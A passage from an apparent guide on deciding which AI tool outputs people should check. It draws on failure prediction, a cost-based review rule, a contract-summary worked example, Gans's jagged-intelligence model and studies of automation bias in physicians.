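| Stated confidence | One extra question | Ordinary use | A percentage, with no dependable reason behind it | Unreliable at picking out failures, even in recent models |
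| Repeated answers | Several runs per case | Ordinary use | Which facts changed between runs | Needs no past results, but misses stable errors |
| Activation probe | Graded answers for training, then very little | The model's internals | A score with no explanation | Tests cover only mathematics and programming |
| Assessor using demand levels | Graded answers, then scoring each new case | Past results | Which demands are high | AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.75 on new benchmarks |
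| Assessor using question text | Graded answers and sometimes heavy computing | Past results | Usually just a score | Lost much more than the demand-based version |

Nobody has compared all of these methods on the same cases, so their AUROC figures cannot be used to rank them. For example, Zhou and colleagues used a broad mixture of tests, while Lugoloobi and colleagues worked within mathematics and programming, where differences between subjects help a predictor less.

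The methods also catch different errors, which is a reason to combine them. Repeated answers can expose a mistake that the tool makes only some of the time, even in a type of contract with no known weakness. An assessor can flag a type of contract that the tool gets wrong in the same way every time. Comparing profiles is most useful when an organisation is considering the tool for work it has never done, because there are no past results to train an assessor on.

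All of these methods will produce a number for a case unlike any in the earlier tests, and that number will look as precise as the others. The Cambridge method partly addresses this by estimating each ability as a range, which is wider where few questions tested that ability. With the other methods, an overseer needs a separate record of the kinds of case the tests covered, and should treat a prediction for any other kind as a guess.

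A simple rule from the failure map is a useful baseline for a more elaborate predictor. Suppose a tenth of the department's contracts have amendments, and the tool gets 22% of those wrong and 2.5% of the others. A rule that flags every amended contract has an AUROC of about 0.71 and catches about half of all the errors. An assessor with an AUROC of 0.75 would be only slightly better by that measure, and it could easily find fewer errors than the rule if the lawyers have time to check only a tenth of the contracts. The department should compare the two on contracts that were not used to build either.

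## Deciding which outputs people should check

A legal department that can predict which summaries are likely to be wrong still has to decide whether to check every summary, some, or none, or to stop using the tool. It can decide differently for different kinds of contract.

The usual advice in medicine is to check every output. According to BMJ (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI system's outputs before acting on them. This policy covers every kind of case, and people can follow it without knowing where the system tends to fail. It also takes the most time, and staff who are short of time may check everything badly.

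It can make sense for people to check none of a tool's outputs when errors are very rare or do little harm, or when people would do no better than the tool. For example, more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examines what would happen if AI cleared the lowest-risk images and no radiologist read them.

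Breast screening also provides some of the best evidence on selective review. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled arrangements in which AI replaced one of the usual two readers for some images. One would have cut the reading workload by 44% but missed a cancer that routine double reading found, while another would have cut it by 37% without missing any. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports a Swedish randomised trial with 80,033 participants, in which AI-supported screening reduced reading by 44.3% and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 people, compared with 5.1 under ordinary double reading. The extra detections could be due to chance, but there was no sign that less reading meant fewer cancers found.

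An organisation can also keep a tool away from the cases it handles worst. Some tools do part of this themselves by abstaining, or giving no answer, when their confidence is low. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a system for online urgent care that made no recommendation in 21% of cases, even though the study included only simple complaints. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes an e-commerce system that answers some cases directly, reasons at length about others, and sends a case to a person when it expects both automated methods to be unreliable.

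### What a map is worth

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans, works out how much an overseer gains from knowing where a tool is unreliable. The model places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The tool has the right answer at certain points on the line and estimates the answers in between from the nearest such point on each side. The right answer drifts randomly along the line, so neighbouring tasks have related answers, but even a small difference between tasks can change the answer.

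For a task at position *x* between known points *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is

σ²(*x*) = (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

This is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. In a gap 8 units wide, it is 0.875 at one unit from the edge and 2 in the middle. In a gap 2 units wide, it never exceeds 0.5. Its average across any gap is one-sixth of the gap's width.

Users cannot see the gaps, and they spend more time in the wide ones than a simple average suggests. Gans compares the tool to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the long spans are more dangerous. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. A person walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If she can accept an average of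 up to 6 metres, she would wrongly think the bridge was acceptable if she relied on the engineer's figure. Doubling the number of supports would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but she would still cover 80% of the distance on the long ones. Likewise, a better AI model can make fewer errors that are just as unevenly spread as before.

To find out when the tool is worth using, the model gives an exactly right answer a value of 1. The value falls as the squared error grows, reaches 0 when the error equals *q*, and is negative beyond that. A high *q* means that mistakes are cheap or easy to correct. If there are λ known points per unit of line on average, scattered at random, then the average squared error is 1/(3λ). Someone without a map, who must use the tool for everything or for nothing, should therefore use it only if

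*q* ≥ 1/(3λ)

Someone with a complete map can use the tool wherever the expected error is below *q* and do her other tasks some other way. The expected error is below *q* near every known point, so even a tool that fails the test above is worth something to her. For example, a tool exactly at the threshold is worth nothing to someone who uses it for everything. By the model's formulas, a user with a complete map would use it for about 61% of her tasks and gain about a third of what a perfect tool would provide.

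Gans treats mandatory checking as a way to get this knowledge one case at a time, and concludes that it is most valuable when a tool is almost good enough to use unchecked. This holds if the user can also choose not to use the tool. A check is then worth up to 0.34 for a tool at the threshold for unchecked use, 0.18 for one with twice that tool's average error, and 0.05 for one with half, where a right answer is worth 1. However, Gans's formula compares checking only with accepting every answer, and on that comparison checking becomes more valuable the worse the tool is.

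Users have to learn where the tool is reliable by checking its answers, and each check helps them judge only similar cases, so learning is slow when cases differ in many ways. For one moderately smooth pattern of reliability, the model's bound implies that halving the remaining uncertainty takes about 2.5 times as many checks if tasks vary along one dimension, and eight times as many if they vary along six. Gans calls this a speed limit, but the bound guarantees a minimum pace, so a department that already suspects problems with amendments could learn faster.

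A user can also stop learning about the tool altogether, because she gets no evidence of how it performs on tasks she doesn't give it. She may avoid using it for a kind of task for years after an update has fixed the problem. Gans calls this the abstention trap.

### How well the model fits real tools

In the model, a benchmark that sampled every gap equally would show half the average error that users experience. Real benchmarks probably do not work this way, since their designers cannot see the gaps. Gans reviews several quite different benchmarks in an appendix. BIG-bench averages results over 204 tasks, many deliberately unusual, and TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Both could make a tool look worse than it is in everyday work. Chatbot Arena takes its prompts from users, so it comes closer to the mix of tasks people bring.

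Users also spread their tasks unevenly along the line. They mostly ask about common things, for which developers tend to have the most training data. If the walker spent 80% of her time on short spans, her average would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 metres, well below the engineer's 5. A benchmark may therefore overstate or understate a tool's reliability in a particular office.

The model also puts all tasks on one line and assumes that the tool makes the best possible guess between known points. With more dimensions, large unexplored regions still contain more tasks than small ones, but the formulas no longer apply. Nobody has measured the gaps in a real language model either, so the numbers from the formulas are best read as illustrations.

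The value of a correct map does not depend on any of these assumptions, because not using a tool where it does more harm than good improves the average result regardless of how the errors are distributed. But an organisation still has to pay for the map, and the map may be wrong.

### A rule for when to check

A check can correct a wrong answer, but it can also spoil a right one. An overseer should check an output when

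*p*·*d*·*L* − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*M* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the overseer catches and corrects an error, and *L* is the loss this avoids. *f* is the chance that the overseer spoils a correct output, and *M* is the resulting loss. The check costs *c*.

Suppose a serious error in a contract summary costs $2,000 on average, whether the tool or a lawyer makes it. A check takes 15 minutes and costs $25. The lawyers catch 70% of errors and spoil 1% of right summaries. An amended contract has a 22% chance of error, so the left side of the rule is

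0.22 × 0.7 × $2,000 − 0.78 × 0.01 × $2,000 = $292

The check is worth making. For a contract without amendments, with a 2.5% chance of error, the same calculation gives $35 − $19.50 = $15.50, which is less than the check costs. If the lawyers never introduced errors into correct summaries, the check would be worth the full $35 and they should make it.

Higher stakes can also justify checking an output. With the same error rates, a contract without amendments becomes worth checking once an error would cost more than about $3,200.

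The rule compares checking an answer with accepting it, so it does not show whether the tool should produce the answer in the first place. Suppose a lawyer can write a summary from scratch for $150 and gets 3% of them seriously wrong. The expected cost per contract, counting errors and the lawyers' time, is then:

| Contracts | Tool, unchecked | Tool, checked | Lawyer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With amendments | $440 | $173 | $210 |
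| Without amendments | $50 | $60 | $210 |

The cheapest choice is to check the tool's summaries of amended contracts and accept the others unchecked. If the lawyers caught fewer than about 62% of the tool's errors, they would do better to write the summaries of amended contracts themselves.

Few organisations know *d* or *f*, although they can estimate an overseer's catch rate by planting known errors among real outputs. Until they know both values, it makes sense to try the rule with a range of them and see whether the decision changes. On these figures, amended contracts would still be worth checking even if the lawyers caught only a tenth of the errors, but the decision on other contracts could easily change.

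When people don't have time to check every output that deserves it, they should start with those that offer the greatest expected gain per minute, which may not be the riskiest. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 answers to finance and science questions, half of them deliberately wrong. A simulated reviewer could check 144 answers. The 144 riskiest included about 142 wrong ones, but the reviewer had clear enough evidence to correct only about 43 of them. The researchers then multiplied each answer's risk by scores for how correctable and how serious that kind of error was. The top 144 answers in this new ranking were all wrong, and about 102 were correctable.

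Across all runs, the new ranking let more serious errors escape review than ranking by risk alone did. In a breakdown of one run, it left unreviewed every answer that exaggerated how widely a finding applied, because the evidence allowed more than one correction. Park and colleagues gave credit only for corrections, but in many workplaces an overseer can block a bad answer without correcting it. A department that uses the new ranking should count a blocked error as caught.

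### Ten thousand contracts

The legal department now has 10,000 contracts to summarise, of which 1,000 have amendments. It has time to check 2,000 summaries. It could pick these at random, or check the summaries of all the amended contracts and 1,000 others. The table compares these plans using the error rates from the department's two earlier test samples.

| | First sample (30% and 2.2%) | Second sample (22% and 2.5%) |
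|---|---|---|
| Errors in all 10,000 summaries | 500 | 445 |
| Errors in 2,000 random summaries | 100 | 89 |
| Errors in all amended contracts plus 1,000 others | 322 | 245 |
| Caught by random checking, if *d* is 70% | 70 | 62 |
| Caught by selective checking, if *d* is 70% | 226 | 172 |

Selective checking catches about three times as many errors for the same amount of work. The department should use the second column for planning because the first sample probably overstated the error rate for amended contracts.

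At 15 minutes each, 2,000 checks take 500 hours. Spreading those hours over all 10,000 summaries would leave three minutes for each. The lawyers would have to catch about 39% of errors at that speed to match the selective plan.

The selective plan still lets about 273 errors through. The lawyers overlook 73 of them, and the other 200 are in the 8,000 summaries that nobody checks.

Under the review rule, an average contract without amendments is not worth checking for its own sake. Most of the 1,000 remaining checks should therefore go to contracts with more money at stake or a warning sign such as a poor scan. The rest should go to contracts drawn at random.

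### Checking low-risk cases at random

The department classifies contracts without amendments as low-risk based on a test that may have missed something or gone out of date. Suppose an update to the tool raises the error rate on these contracts from 2.5% to 6%. Across 9,000 contracts, that adds 315 errors, more than all the amended contracts contain. Lawyers who check only amended contracts would not notice the increase. If they also checked 300 randomly chosen contracts without amendments, they could expect to find about 13 errors, up from 5 before the update.

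A tool can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, so its consistency can't replace these checks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked three small open models questions about company filings, then repeated each question eight times. On one of the two tests, 15% to 23% of the answers that matched all eight repeats were wrong, depending on the model. About 62% of Qwen3-8B's errors were in these unanimous answers, so a reviewer who checked only the answers that varied would have missed most of its errors.

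Reading the model's internal activations helped find errors, but random checks were still needed. The 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers that a probe of those activations rated riskiest contained 45% of the errors, compared with 37% when the model judged its own answers. Even a perfect ranking could have put only about two thirds of the errors in that 20%, because 30% of all the answers were wrong. These models make far more mistakes than current commercial ones, so the percentages will not apply to a modern tool.

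The department should choose these cases at random and keep their results separate from those of the targeted checks, which are a poor guide to the error rate elsewhere. A second expert should also grade some of the random cases, as in the original tests.

The department can use the same approach to get out of the abstention trap. If it has stopped using the tool for leases, it can occasionally run the tool on a few leases that lawyers have already summarised and compare the results, without anyone having to rely on the tool's version.

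### When human review makes results worse

The risk that an overseer will change right answers to wrong ones matters more as tools improve. Suppose a tool is wrong 1% of the time and an overseer corrects 70% of its errors. If the overseer also changes more than about 0.7% of the tool's right answers to wrong ones, checking makes the results worse, even if it takes no time or money.

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that medicine is approaching this point. The essay's opening, which appears in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, limits the claim to cognitive work such as diagnosis and choosing tests. They argue that once AI alone consistently does such a task better than physicians alone, adding a physician to correct its errors will probably make care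 worse.

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while a group of 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. The essay gives two reasons why physicians might lower a better system's performance. People often override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate, and physicians who rely on AI may lose their own skills. The authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of them have a financial interest, since Neal Khosla runs Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

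Their general claim rests partly on a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better (−0.54).

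Two tasks from one of these experiments show the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%, so people must have overturned at least 5% of the AI's right answers. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with its advice, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

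Those experiments mostly predate generative AI, but a newer analysis found much the same. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code studies of generative AI, and obtained 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 results included the AI working alone, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The earlier finding was also less stable than its average suggests. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

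This research mainly covers arrangements in which a person receives the AI's advice and then decides every case, as in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis. In selective review, by contrast, a person steps in only where the tool is likely to be wrong. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, too few to show whether doing so helped. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, but those experiments may also have differed from the others in other ways.

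The contract example shows how dividing the work could help. Working alone, the lawyers get 3% of all summaries wrong. The tool gets 22% wrong for contracts with amendments and 2.5% wrong for those without, or 4.45% overall. If the lawyers summarise the amended contracts and the tool summarises the rest, the overall error rate is 2.55%, lower than either achieves alone. A tool can also be better than people on average but much worse on one kind of case. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) warns that the predictions of people and AI do not generally reveal where each has the advantage, even if both state well-calibrated probabilities, so an organisation needs graded results to find out.

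*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard on a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one measure, but access to its results did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave the AI too little weight. Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's result only when they are unsure. This would keep clinicians from needlessly overruling the AI, but its confident errors would reach patients unless someone also checked a random sample of the cases it read alone.

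Critics of the *JAMA* essay question whether AI has been shown to give better care. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, objects that many of the studies measure steps such as gathering information or following guidelines, often with simulated patients. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where an AI system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The AI in that trial supported clinicians, so the trial did not test AI alone, but it shows that improving such steps does not necessarily improve patients' outcomes. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios, in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), that physicians "have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people. His argument is about what patients are owed, so accuracy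 figures cannot settle it.

There is also evidence that people can make a strong system more accurate. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study where groups of several people and several AI models diagnosed written cases most reliably, because people and AI made different mistakes. Assembling such a group for every case would cost far more than using a single reviewer. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* reports a small study at one hospital, in which professionals rated written explanations of end-of-life care. About 85% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised scored at least 4, compared with 65% of texts by physicians alone and 53% by AI alone. The 2024 meta-analysis also found that combinations of people and AI did better at creating content than at choosing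 between options, so revising a contract summary may be safer than deciding whether to overrule a diagnosis.

The *JAMA* argument is strongest where AI is better than the available people on every important kind of case and those people would have the final say. An average score cannot show that the AI is better on every important kind of case, and an update can make it worse on some of them. Where both conditions hold, an organisation can stop staff from overriding individual answers but keep the random checks. Reviewers who record disagreements for a second person to investigate can still uncover new failures, with much less risk of changing a right answer to a wrong one.

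## What the overseer has to know

A risk score can identify which contract summary a lawyer should check, but she still has to recognise what is wrong with it. To do that, she needs to know the domain (what a right answer looks like), the tool (where it tends to fail) and the setting (what happens to the output next). Some errors are visible only to someone with a particular one of these kinds of knowledge.

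### Domain, tool and setting

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test of domain knowledge in which GPT-4 wrote "illness scripts" for 184 diseases, each linking a disease's risk factors, mechanism and symptoms. Clinical experts judged 56% of the scripts good enough for teaching, 28% partly deficient and 16% inadequate. GPT-4 is an old model, so the percentages are out of date. But even a reader who knew its exact error rate would have needed to know the diseases to tell which scripts were inadequate.

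The Epic Sepsis Model shows why the overseer also has to know the tool. It warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

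A doctor who knows sepsis well might still feel reassured when the model gives no alert. The published figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis, and that the model gave no alert in 44 of those. It also gave no alert in about 775 of the other 934. About 5.4% of the 819 stays without an alert therefore involved sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all stays, so the lack of an alert was little reason for reassurance. Doctors could not have worked this out on the ward because they saw one patient at a time.

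Knowledge of the setting would have exposed a fault in a program that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. Its developers used past spending on a patient as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program passed over many Black patients who needed help. A check against spending would have found the scores accurate, even though they did not reliably identify the patients with the greatest medical need, which was their purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues audited the program using data on 49,618 patients and simulated a version based on a direct measure of illness, which raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

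In the legal department, the overseer needs to know the setting mostly to judge how serious an error is. Suppose the sales team copies renewal dates from the summaries into a calendar and never opens the contracts again. A wrong date may go unnoticed until a contract has renewed for another year. If a lawyer rereads every contract before renewal, the same mistake takes a few minutes to fix. The lawyer checking the summary can't see from the document whether anyone will reread the contract, so somebody has to tell her.

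One person rarely has all this knowledge. Lawyers know contracts, whoever ran the tests knows where the tool fails, and the sales team knows how it uses the dates. An organisation can divide the knowledge among them as long as it reaches the person who decides.

### Faulty advice to trained physicians

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. If professional expertise prevented it, an organisation could rely more on appointing good professionals as overseers.

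*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this question from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference material and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

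Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in graded the answers, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps. Participants given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with faulty advice, an adjusted difference of 18 percentage points.

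These averages cover all six cases, but only three came with faulty advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with faulty advice was about twice as large, or 28 points on the main score.

Some of that gap may arise because the physicians with faulty advice missed out on good advice, rather than from automation bias. The comparison group had correct advice available on every case, and no group worked without ChatGPT. Other evidence suggests that missing good advice is not the whole explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy below the level people reached without AI recommendations.

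The trial also cannot show whether the course was useful because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it. The course might have prevented an even larger drop. The cases were fictitious, the model is now out of date, and a hospital would soon stop using a tool that was wrong on half its cases. The trial is good evidence that qualified doctors with general training in AI can still be misled, but it does not show how often this happens in practice.

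### Physicians who could see the results

In another experiment, doctors followed an AI's labels even though the results of their own decisions contradicted them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, recruited physicians through an online survey platform and asked them to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients. According to the instructions, an AI had classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The drug had the same effect on everyone, so the labels were useless.

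The first version had 105 physicians. Patients recovered 70% of the time with the drug and 20% without it, so the best policy was to treat everybody. Physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those labelled low-sensitivity. At those recovery rates, leaving 13 of the 30 low-sensitivity patients untreated meant six or seven fewer recoveries, compared with one or two fewer in the high-sensitivity group.

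Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. On average they gave it 51 for the patients the AI had rated as low-sensitivity, but overestimated it at 69.5 for the highly sensitive ones.

In the second version, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing. Patients recovered 70% of the time with or without it, so the right rating was 0. The physicians treated 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and rated the drug at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

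The task was harder than DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) implies when it attributes this to professional laziness. By following the labels, physicians gave themselves less evidence to learn from. In the first version, the average physician left only about three highly sensitive patients untreated, too few to show how many would recover without the drug. In the second, counting the results would have shown that patients recovered about as often without the drug as with it. The average physician treated about 34 patients, of whom about 24 recovered, and left about 26 untreated, of whom about 18 recovered. But the results arrived one by one, and people tend to think an action causes a good outcome when both are frequent.

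It was also reasonable for the physicians to follow the labels at first, since they had no other information about the patients and no warning that the AI was untested. Vinas and colleagues think participants probably assumed someone had validated it. They also advise caution in applying the results to real clinics, where doctors know far more about each patient. No group in the experiment received the same labels from a human expert, so the results don't show that physicians believed the labels more because they came from an AI. In the first version of the experiment, physicians' general attitude to AI had no detectable effect on how often they gave the drug, and neither did how reliable they thought this AI was.

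### Experts and non-experts

Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 among internet users without medical training. The disease and the drug were invented, so the physicians' medical knowledge could not have exposed the false labels. The experiment tested whether physicians learn from results better than other people do, so it does not show that expertise is no protection. Even the comparison of how well the two groups learn is imprecise, because Vinas and colleagues did not describe the labels as coming from an AI.

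Sánchez reviews a better test of domain knowledge, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms to a standard category. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
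|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled readers' chance of answering correctly when the tool's suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group answered incorrectly in more than half of those cases. When the suggestions were right, the groups performed almost equally well. A hospital that assessed its readers on a tool's usual, mostly correct output would therefore see little reason to prefer the experienced ones. The effect in practice may be much larger or smaller, because the suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, far more often than those of tools in clinical use, and no real patient was affected.

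*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others do. Experts may also gain less when the tool is right. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less-experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but made no difference to specialists. The less-experienced physicians gained much less when the model's answers were biased. An organisation that uses AI to let junior staff do specialist work is therefore relying on the people who benefit most from the tool and are least able to tell when it is wrong.

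Even good doctors can fail to recognise correct advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why physicians using GPT-4 scored so far below GPT-4 alone.

A tool can also mislead by leaving something out. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined mammograms with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and its organisers had chosen cases with many AI errors.

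In one experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Automation bias may therefore have little to do with machines, and an overseer who has learned to be wary of AI may still be misled by a colleague who passes on its answer.

### Knowing how a tool works

An organisation might explain to its overseers how a tool works, hoping they will then know when to distrust it. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 48 people who had little experience of AI writing assistants. Each wrote a cover letter for a job, using an assistant that suggested up to five ways to continue the text on request.

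Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that covered the same material and also explained how the assistant works, including how a language model generates the suggestions, how the program filters them and how the writer's text affects them. The researchers had set the program to put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions. They expected the people who knew how the assistant worked to catch more of these mistakes.

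The people who watched the longer video did not catch more errors, and their finished letters contained more mistakes per word, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. They had learned what the video taught, since they did better on questions about how the assistant worked. In an exploratory analysis, they had also accepted more faulty suggestions per word. A larger share of the suggestions they accepted were faulty, but that difference could be chance. The two groups' letters were equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

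Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent, so that people trusted it too much. The longer-video group did rate the assistant easier to use, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

There are two reasons to doubt that explanations generally do harm. In a pilot with eight people, the result was the opposite. Errors appeared in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked, compared with 22% of those accepted by the others. In the main study, 16 of the 24 people who saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the long one. This difference had no apparent effect on which faulty suggestions people accepted, but it could have affected the mistakes they made themselves. The safer conclusion is that knowing how the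 assistant worked did not help.

The program chose at random which suggestions to spoil, so no explanation of how it worked could have shown a writer which ones to distrust. The useful fact was that two in five suggestions contained a mistake, which was a reason to read every one closely. Participants in both groups noticed that there were errors, but some apparently let them through anyway.

Knowing how a system works can help when it lets people predict where the system will fail. Rismani and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Drivers who understood its logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to operate it. A lawyer who learns in general terms how language models produce text still won't know that her tool has trouble with amendments. The physicians' 20-hour course also covered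 language models in general. Neither study tested whether giving people a failure map helps.

### When to use an independent route to the answer

Some outputs are easy to check by looking. Sánchez suggests that AI helps with mammograms and colonoscopies partly because the program points to a spot the doctor can inspect. Checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose, however, takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is a hypothesis, but it fits a finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

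When a wrong output would look much like a right one, an overseer needs an independent way to reach the answer, so that whatever misled the tool does not also mislead the overseer. Suppose a tool summarizes a contract but overlooks an amendment that changes the notice period from 30 days to 60. A lawyer who compares the summary with the clause it cites will find that they match. To catch the error, she has to look for amendments in the contract file herself.

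An overseer may be able to check a physical fact independently by measuring it again. If a nurse has entered a patient's temperature wrongly, the error can mislead both a sepsis program and a doctor who rereads the record, but taking the temperature again avoids the problem.

A computer can check other outputs formally, by adding up an invoice, running software against a set of tests, or verifying every step of a proof written in a formal language. A person still has to confirm that the check covers the right thing. An invoice's total can be added correctly even if the tool left out a line, and a proof can pass every step even if its theorem isn't the one the reader needed.

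The tool's own explanation is not an independent check on its answer. In Akimitsu's economics experiment, distracted models gave answers that followed from their written reasoning almost as often as they had without the distraction. Sánchez adds that many explanations of AI predictions are approximations computed after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A second AI model is only a partly independent check, because models can share weaknesses. In the Stanford puzzle study, three models from different companies largely agreed on which puzzles were hard.

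A second person is more useful if they work from the source before seeing the tool's answer. Xu, a researcher quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, reports that laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first.

Going back to the source is usually the slowest part of a check, so the overseer's catch rate, which is used in the rule for deciding when to check an output, depends on how much time they have. If a lawyer has three minutes to read a summary and no time to open the contract, an organisation should not assume that she catches 70% of the errors.

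### When nobody can judge the output

Sometimes nobody available can tell whether an output is right. If that is because the organisation lacks the expertise, it can hire someone who has it. For example, a company where nobody reads Portuguese can hire a Portuguese-speaking lawyer to grade a sample of the tool's summaries of Portuguese contracts, and avoid using the tool on such contracts until the grading is done.

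An overseer may be unable to judge a prediction because the event has not happened yet. The organisation can record each prediction and compare it with the outcome later. A single outcome shows very little, but over many cases the organisation can check the tool's calibration, such as whether about a tenth of the patients given a 10% risk of sepsis go on to develop it.

Acting on a prediction can spoil the comparison between predictions and outcomes. A patient who gets early treatment because of an alert may never develop sepsis, and the alert then looks false. One way to avoid this is to run the tool for a while without showing its output to staff, but that works only before the organisation starts to rely on it.

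Other faults, like the sepsis program's missed cases and the use of spending as a measure of illness, can't be seen in any single case, however careful the doctor is. Finding them takes someone with access to many cases, who can compare error rates between groups and check the scores against a direct measure of what the organisation cares about.

An overseer may also be able to divide an output into parts that people can judge. Nobody can verify a ten-year sales forecast today, but an analyst can check last year's figures, the arithmetic and the assumed growth rate. If nobody can check the parts that matter most, the organisation can limit the tool to decisions it can easily reverse, or not use it.

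### What the EU AI Act requires

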